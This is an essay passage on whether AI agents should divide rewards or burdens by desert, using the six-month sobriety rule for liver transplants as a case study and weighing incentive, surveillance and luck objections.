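Developers' published guidance mostly treats past conduct as evidence about what someone will do next. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude may be more cautious about related tasks if a user or a business has shown clearly harmful intentions, and that it can be suspicious of other AI agents that show ill intent. It also says Claude should keep caring about the wellbeing of people in a conversation whom it doesn't represent, such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude might therefore give less help with locks to someone who asked for help with a theft, but the guidance doesn't tell it to make that person's life worse.

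*Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that OpenAI doesn't train models to choose which instructions to follow according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Writing a universal list of what each deed earns would put it in much the same position. But even without such a list, a model will need some idea of what counts toward desert if an employer asks it to divide a bonus pool fairly.

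### Alcohol and liver transplants

Doctors have faced a similar problem with patients whose livers fail because of drinking. KFF Health News' *6 Months to Live or Die* describes a father whose doctors said that only a transplant could save him, but who was ineligible because he had not been sober for six months. According to the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD), a 1997 report endorsed the six-month rule because it gave the liver time to recover and showed whether the patient was likely to stay sober. AASLD adds that the rule came to work as a punishment for many patients, whether or not that was the intent.

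A designer encoding this rule would first need to know its purpose. If the six months are a test of whether a transplant will succeed, the rule should change when the evidence does. Harvard Gazette's *Who deserves a liver transplant* (2023) reports that patients with alcohol-related disease do about as well after a transplant as other patients, if not better. It also reports that many people with severe alcohol-related hepatitis die within six months of diagnosis, so for them the test can amount to a refusal. If the rule instead expresses the view that drinkers deserve a liver less, none of this evidence counts against it. *Ethical and pragmatic considerations in early liver transplant for alcohol-related liver disease*, a webinar hosted by AST, sensibly separates the question of whether allocation should depend on personal responsibility from the question of whether it should depend on the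 risk of relapse.

The designer would then have to specify the desert base. Drinking is easy to record, but addiction may have left one patient with much less choice than another, and a patient may not have known the risk. Under a six-month limit, older drinking also stops counting, which is odd if the rule is about desert, since the damage may have taken decades. And because a liver can't be divided in proportion to desert, small errors about desert could decide who lives.

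Medicine has been moving away from the six-month rule. CDTRP's *Transplant Listing and Allocation* (2022) describes legal challenges to it and a pilot project in Canada, where programmes had adopted it in the 1990s. *Early liver transplantation in alcohol-associated liver disease* (2026) calls transplants before six months of sobriety a standard treatment for carefully selected patients whom other treatments don't help. An AI trained on older decisions would have learned the rule, but probably not which of its purposes the doctors had in mind.

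### Whether to build one

One reason to allocate by desert is that many people care about it. If an agent gave Ann and Bo equal pay regardless of who worked, meritocrats would think this unjust, and some might refuse to work with the agent. Rewarding contribution also encourages people to contribute. *A utilitarian justification of desert in distributive justice* (2005) argues that a simple utilitarian defence of desert, in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, can succeed. If it does, someone could build a desert-sensitive agent without thinking that desert has value in itself.

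An unreliable record weakens the incentive to work. If Ann knows the agent's record is right 80 percent of the time, she can expect 6.23 units on a day when she works and 3.77 on a day when Bo works instead. Working gains her 2.46 units, compared with 6 if the record were perfect. A record that is wrong one time in five therefore removes nearly three-fifths of the incentive, because the agent also hedges against errors. A utilitarian also has a reason to monitor people, then, but only as far as the extra work is worth the intrusion.

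Luck is a more basic problem. Rawls argued that nobody deserves the family and social circumstances they are born into, which help to determine how talented and hardworking they become. Rewarding effort rather than output removes some of this luck. People did this in the box-lifting experiment, but the experimenters told them exactly how hard each contestant tried. A real employer who sees someone move four boxes would need to know that person's strength, health and sleep to work out how much effort it took. So an agent that tries to reduce the role of luck needs far more surveillance. If it respects people's privacy instead, it will often reward them for being strong rather than for trying hard.

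The case for desert is strongest when the agent is sharing out rewards it can adjust later. If it underpays Ann this week and someone corrects the mistake, it can use its record of deeds and payments to make up the difference next week. Nobody can compensate a patient who died without a liver, or fully compensate an innocent man who spent ten years in prison. Designers could therefore let desert affect bonuses but not punishment or the allocation of scarce organs. They would give up little that people agree on, since many who blame the drinker would still toss a coin for the kidney.
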